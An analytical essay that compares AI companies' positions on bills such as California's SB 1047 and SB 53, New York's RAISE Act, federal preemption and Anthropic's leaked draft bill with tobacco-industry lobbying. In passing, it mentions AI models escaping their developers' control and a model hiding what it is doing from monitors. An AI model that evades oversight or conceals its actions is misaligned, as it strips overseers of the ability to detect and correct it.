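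Lifland also quotes Amodei's answer. Amodei thinks pausing is neither feasible nor desirable and that it is possible to build AI safely, and he says that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His view is compatible with Hubinger's statement that the company isn't clearly on track, because building AI safely could be possible even if Anthropic isn't on schedule to do it. But the promise resembles the one George Weissman made for Philip Morris in 1954. Amodei's promise depends on what the company comes to believe, and in the quoted sentence he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind.

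## Do the companies act on their warnings when a law is proposed?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis gave up nothing when they signed the extinction statement in 2023. Companies have more to lose from a bill, because it sets out duties and penalties and legislators want to know whether they support it. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone should accept substantial expense to reduce that risk. The payoff condition also suggests that a company's statements are most informative while a strict bill is pending.

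An executive who fears AI may still oppose a bill because it is badly written, so a company's reasons matter as much as its position.

### Doubting the hazard and doubting the remedy

A company can resist a law by claiming that its product is safe, or that nobody knows whether it is dangerous. This is hazard doubt, the kind that tobacco companies manufactured. A company can also accept the danger but object to the proposed law, arguing that it comes too early, adds to a patchwork of state rules or would let China win. This remedy doubt isn't manufactured doubt, because it doesn't make evidence of harm look unsettled, but it can delay a law just as long.

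The tobacco industry benefited from a mild federal law that blocked stronger requirements. In 1965 Congress required cigarette packs to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but for the next few years barred states and federal agencies from requiring warnings in advertisements. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a later version of the law also stopped smokers from suing under state law over inadequate warnings in advertisements.

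Saying that a bill comes too early can express doubt about either the remedy or the hazard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called a California AI bill "premature" and said it would duplicate federal work. Calling a bill premature is remedy doubt if the reason is that nobody has worked out how to test models, but a polite form of hazard doubt if the reason is that nobody has shown the models are dangerous. In the second case, it has the same weakness as other calls for more evidence unless the speaker says what evidence would be enough.

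### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. According to McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. It would have required their developers to follow safety and security protocols and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if their carelessness led to a disaster.

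OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely and did not dispute that they might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He cited that danger as a reason to oppose the bill, arguing that such weapons are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the experts. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and weaken the American lead over China.

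Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". His reply is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board. But Kwon didn't argue that any of the safety duties were unnecessary or impossible to carry out.

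Kwon's case depended on the federal government regulating AI instead. In August 2024, he cited President Biden's executive order on AI, companies' voluntary promises to the White House, and several bills in Congress. President Trump revoked the order five months later, and Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation had largely stalled. Kwon couldn't have known this would happen, but anyone who recommends waiting for a better law takes the risk that it won't come.

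In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote that AI companies might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or of helping to make biological weapons. They complained that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill.

Anthropic's position was harder to classify. In July it told legislators that the bill's aims were worthy but that it would support the bill only if they changed it. At Anthropic's suggestion, legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a disaster had happened. The threat of a lawsuit afterwards may deter a company from causing a moderate disaster, but it offers little protection against extinction, the danger Amodei had signed a statement about.

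Legislators accepted many but not all of Anthropic's other changes. On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was "not certain of this". The company neither endorsed nor fought the bill. It had weakened the bill and then helped it a little, as we would expect from a company that wanted some regulation but also had a business to protect.

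Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. According to ThePrint, Meta complained that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the existential risk behind the bill as an illusion, which is doubt about the hazard itself. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to obey the law, said California should probably pass the bill.

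Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much less demanding. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI had used the same preference as a reason to oppose SB 1047, but Anthropic's endorsement shows that a company can prefer federal regulation and still support a state law.

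Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the law, because it already published most of what the law required. Its support is still some evidence of sincerity, since the law let the state enforce promises that the company could otherwise have dropped.

OpenAI supported SB 53 only after legislators had finished considering it. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom suggesting that the state treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements. A year later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law among those that OpenAI "has supported".

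Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that worked on SB 53, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Kwon replied that Encode had backed Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI and that the company wanted to know who was funding the group. A defendant may reasonably ask about funding, but messages about a state bill have little to do with it. The subpoena resembles the tobacco companies' treatment of critics more than anything OpenAI has written about the hazard resembles what those companies wrote.

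New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with larger fines than those in California's SB 53. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position but worried that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that it applied only to large companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after reducing the fines and bringing the text closer to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support.

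By September 2026 OpenAI had gone further, and Lehane announced its support for four more California bills, which covered independent assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and companies that make DNA to order. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. That is a good reason to change position. But OpenAI also risked little by doing so then, because all four bills had already passed the legislature and it could no longer lose an argument over their wording. Newsom could still have vetoed them, though, as he had SB 1047.

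### Overriding state laws

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption spares companies from following 50 sets of rules, but if the federal law sets only weak rules or none, it leaves the subject with little or no regulation.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without passing a federal safety law. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 that July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Amodei had argued against it in the *New York Times*, calling a ten-year ban too blunt. In March, OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. They cited innovation and competition with China, and neither said that AI was harmless.

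The two companies' June 2026 proposals were closer but still differed on this subject. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption far more fully than it did the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessments. If Congress enacted only the finished parts, the states would lose their powers before the federal system could work.

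Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the one the company was proposing. The mandatory tests Amodei called for would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

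### Money in elections

The political spending also puts the two companies on different sides. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It favours light federal rules that would override state laws. Fortune (2026) reported that people regard Lehane as a force behind it, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a leading donor. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025. The money was their own, not OpenAI's, so the donations are better evidence of what Brockman wants than of the company's policy.

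One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir. OpenAI can support the RAISE Act while its president helps fund attacks on Bores, but a legislator considering a similar law would probably give more attention to the attacks.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group's network bought advertisements for Bores. Meta set up its own super PACs to back candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic's donation is hard to explain if its warnings are only for show, because the money supported politicians who favour stricter rules while the White House was hostile to them. But those politicians may also be grateful to Anthropic when they decide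 what a strict law should contain.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been passing around Congress. A company's private requests are especially useful evidence because they aren't meant to impress the public.

Under the leaked bill described in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

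Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified several differences:

- Evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
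- The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
- State courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Calvin thought the last of these might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim also thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, escaped models and automated AI research.

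In June Amodei had told the public that government should be able to block dangerous models. The draft gives government that power, but with so many conditions that officials could seldom use it in time. One condition is that the risk be "imminent", which is particularly hard to show when a model hides what it is doing. The gap between Anthropic's public and private positions concerns how much regulation it wanted, unlike the gap at Exxon or Philip Morris, which concerned how dangerous the company thought its product was.

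Hashim offers a plausible explanation. The Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic, and a company in that position would want a judge to stand between it and any official who could shut it down. That fear may be justified, but the protection would also cover every less careful developer.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices that had asked for it, and left out some of what the company eventually wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulating a bill is telling legislators what to ask for. Legislators usually bargain down from a proposal, so a safety company that starts with a weak one is likely to end up with something weaker.

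Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause. At the end of November, Amodei proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with access like an employee's, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower development when safety requires it. In December he conceded that the company should not have made the October document look like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report with a translation of his post, says he promised that Anthropic will support all five measures and that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so he may soon have to specify which bills he supports.

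### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his five measures, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented these limits as part of keeping people in charge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

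They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that assigns equal probability to 20 possible next words has a perplexity of 20. Narrowing the choice to four equally likely words lowers the perplexity to 4, which is a better score. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can break into a network or deceive the people watching it.

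The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. It therefore falls short of a standard stated in advance, although Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Tobacco companies offered voluntary agreements to avoid laws, and this proposal could serve the same purpose if governments accepted it instead of a law. OpenAI's stated policy is that industry standards should add to mandatory federal rules, not replace them.

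### Which doubts the companies raised

| Company | Doubt about the hazard | Doubt about the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None in its letter on SB 1047, and in 2026 it cited growing danger as a reason for laws | A patchwork of state laws, lost innovation, competition with China |
| Anthropic | None | Objected to enforcement before harm occurs, and later to government power over models without a court's approval |
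| Google | None in its reported arguments | Wanted federal rules to displace state ones |
| Meta | Yes: LeCun called the existential risk behind SB 1047 an illusion | The bill would make California unfavourable to AI |

Of the four companies, only Meta could fit the manufactured-doubt template on this point, and only if its leaders privately accepted the danger. There is no evidence that they did. The other three used the kind of argument about innovation that Birhane and colleagues found most often in news reports.

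Doubt about a remedy is easier to test than doubt about a hazard, because legislators can amend the bill to meet a company's objection and see whether the company then supports it. Anthropic did support SB 1047 after it was amended, though hesitantly. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead of state ones, and by 2026 it was supporting both. It could still show that it sincerely prefers federal rules by backing a strong federal bill before the bill is certain to pass.

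### Do the warnings serve to burden smaller rivals?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the opposite accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng similarly criticises big AI companies that call AI dangerous in order to block free open-source models that compete with theirs. He compares these companies with oil companies that spread fear of nuclear power. Sacks and Ng have both invested in start-ups, so they have interests of their own, but the incentive they describe is real because rules with a high fixed cost favour large firms.

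Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with a law costs any company $20 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million a year, and about 0.03% for one that takes in $60 billion.

The laws Anthropic supported, however, were aimed at large developers. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks, so the small company in the example would pay nothing to comply. SB 1047 covered only models costing more than $100 million. Lehane also wants federal safety rules to apply to a "handful" of well-funded laboratories and not to start-ups. These thresholds put the burden on the companies said to be seeking an advantage.

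The companies' conduct also doesn't fit the theory that they want regulation to protect them from smaller competitors. The Obsolete Newsletter notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all strongly opposed SB 1047. If the bill had protected large firms from small ones, at least Google and OpenAI should have welcomed it. Clark worried that the RAISE Act's fines might hurt small companies, which would be an odd concern if he were trying to hurt them.

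There is some evidence on the other side. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that the government license the most powerful models, which can keep newcomers out. But two years later, when OpenAI was much bigger and had more to protect, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A threshold can also start to apply to a challenger just as it becomes a serious competitor. At $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical compliance cost would be 4% of revenue.

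The thresholds weaken Ng's point about open-source models less than Sacks' point about start-ups. A small company may never reach the threshold but still depend on a free model from Meta, which would. If a law makes Meta responsible for what strangers do with that model, Meta may stop releasing it. This is a good reason to write such laws carefully, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI invented the danger. OpenAI has also said that frontier safety rules should not restrict open models in general.

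Regulatory capture is a more convincing charge against the October draft, though not in the form that Sacks and Ng describe. Self-certified evaluators and a ban on stricter state laws would help every frontier developer, because each could cite a federal law while having little to fear from it.

### Philip Morris and the law of 2009

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, spent much of the 2000s asking Congress to regulate tobacco. In June 2009 President Obama signed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. The law banned most flavours and words such as "light", and let the agency limit ingredients. Philip Morris had supported the law, while its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, had opposed it.

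The law, which opponents called the Marlboro Monopoly Act, suited Philip Morris. The company sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, and limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from Marlboro. New products would need the agency's permission, while most of those already on sale could stay on the market. Congress also forbade the agency to ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine.

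In 2005 the public health researchers Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found from internal documents that Philip Morris wanted regulation as part of an effort to repair its reputation, which executives hoped would make the business more stable and restore the company's political influence. By then Philip Morris had publicly acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. A company can therefore admit the danger and ask for regulation for reasons that have little to do with public health. Philip Morris was campaigning for the law when Kessler ruled that it had committed fraud and was likely to offend again.

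The company and other cigarette makers later asked the courts to lift Kessler's orders, arguing that federal regulation under the law now made further fraud unlikely. The D.C. Circuit refused in 2012.

Philip Morris's self-interested support didn't make the tobacco law a bad one. Many public health groups had worked for the law, and some had negotiated with Philip Morris, because they thought a law the company backed was better than none. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could likewise benefit the public, whatever the company's motive.

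The Philip Morris case is a reason to be careful about proposals to slow AI down. A limit on advertising tends to preserve a market leader's position, and a limit on the pace of research could do the same. Amodei proposed a limit on research when Anthropic was ahead. But Altman and Musk responded favourably, as Karpf notes, even though each had a company that might have wanted to overtake Anthropic. If the only effect were to protect Anthropic's lead, they should have objected, as Reynolds and Lorillard did.
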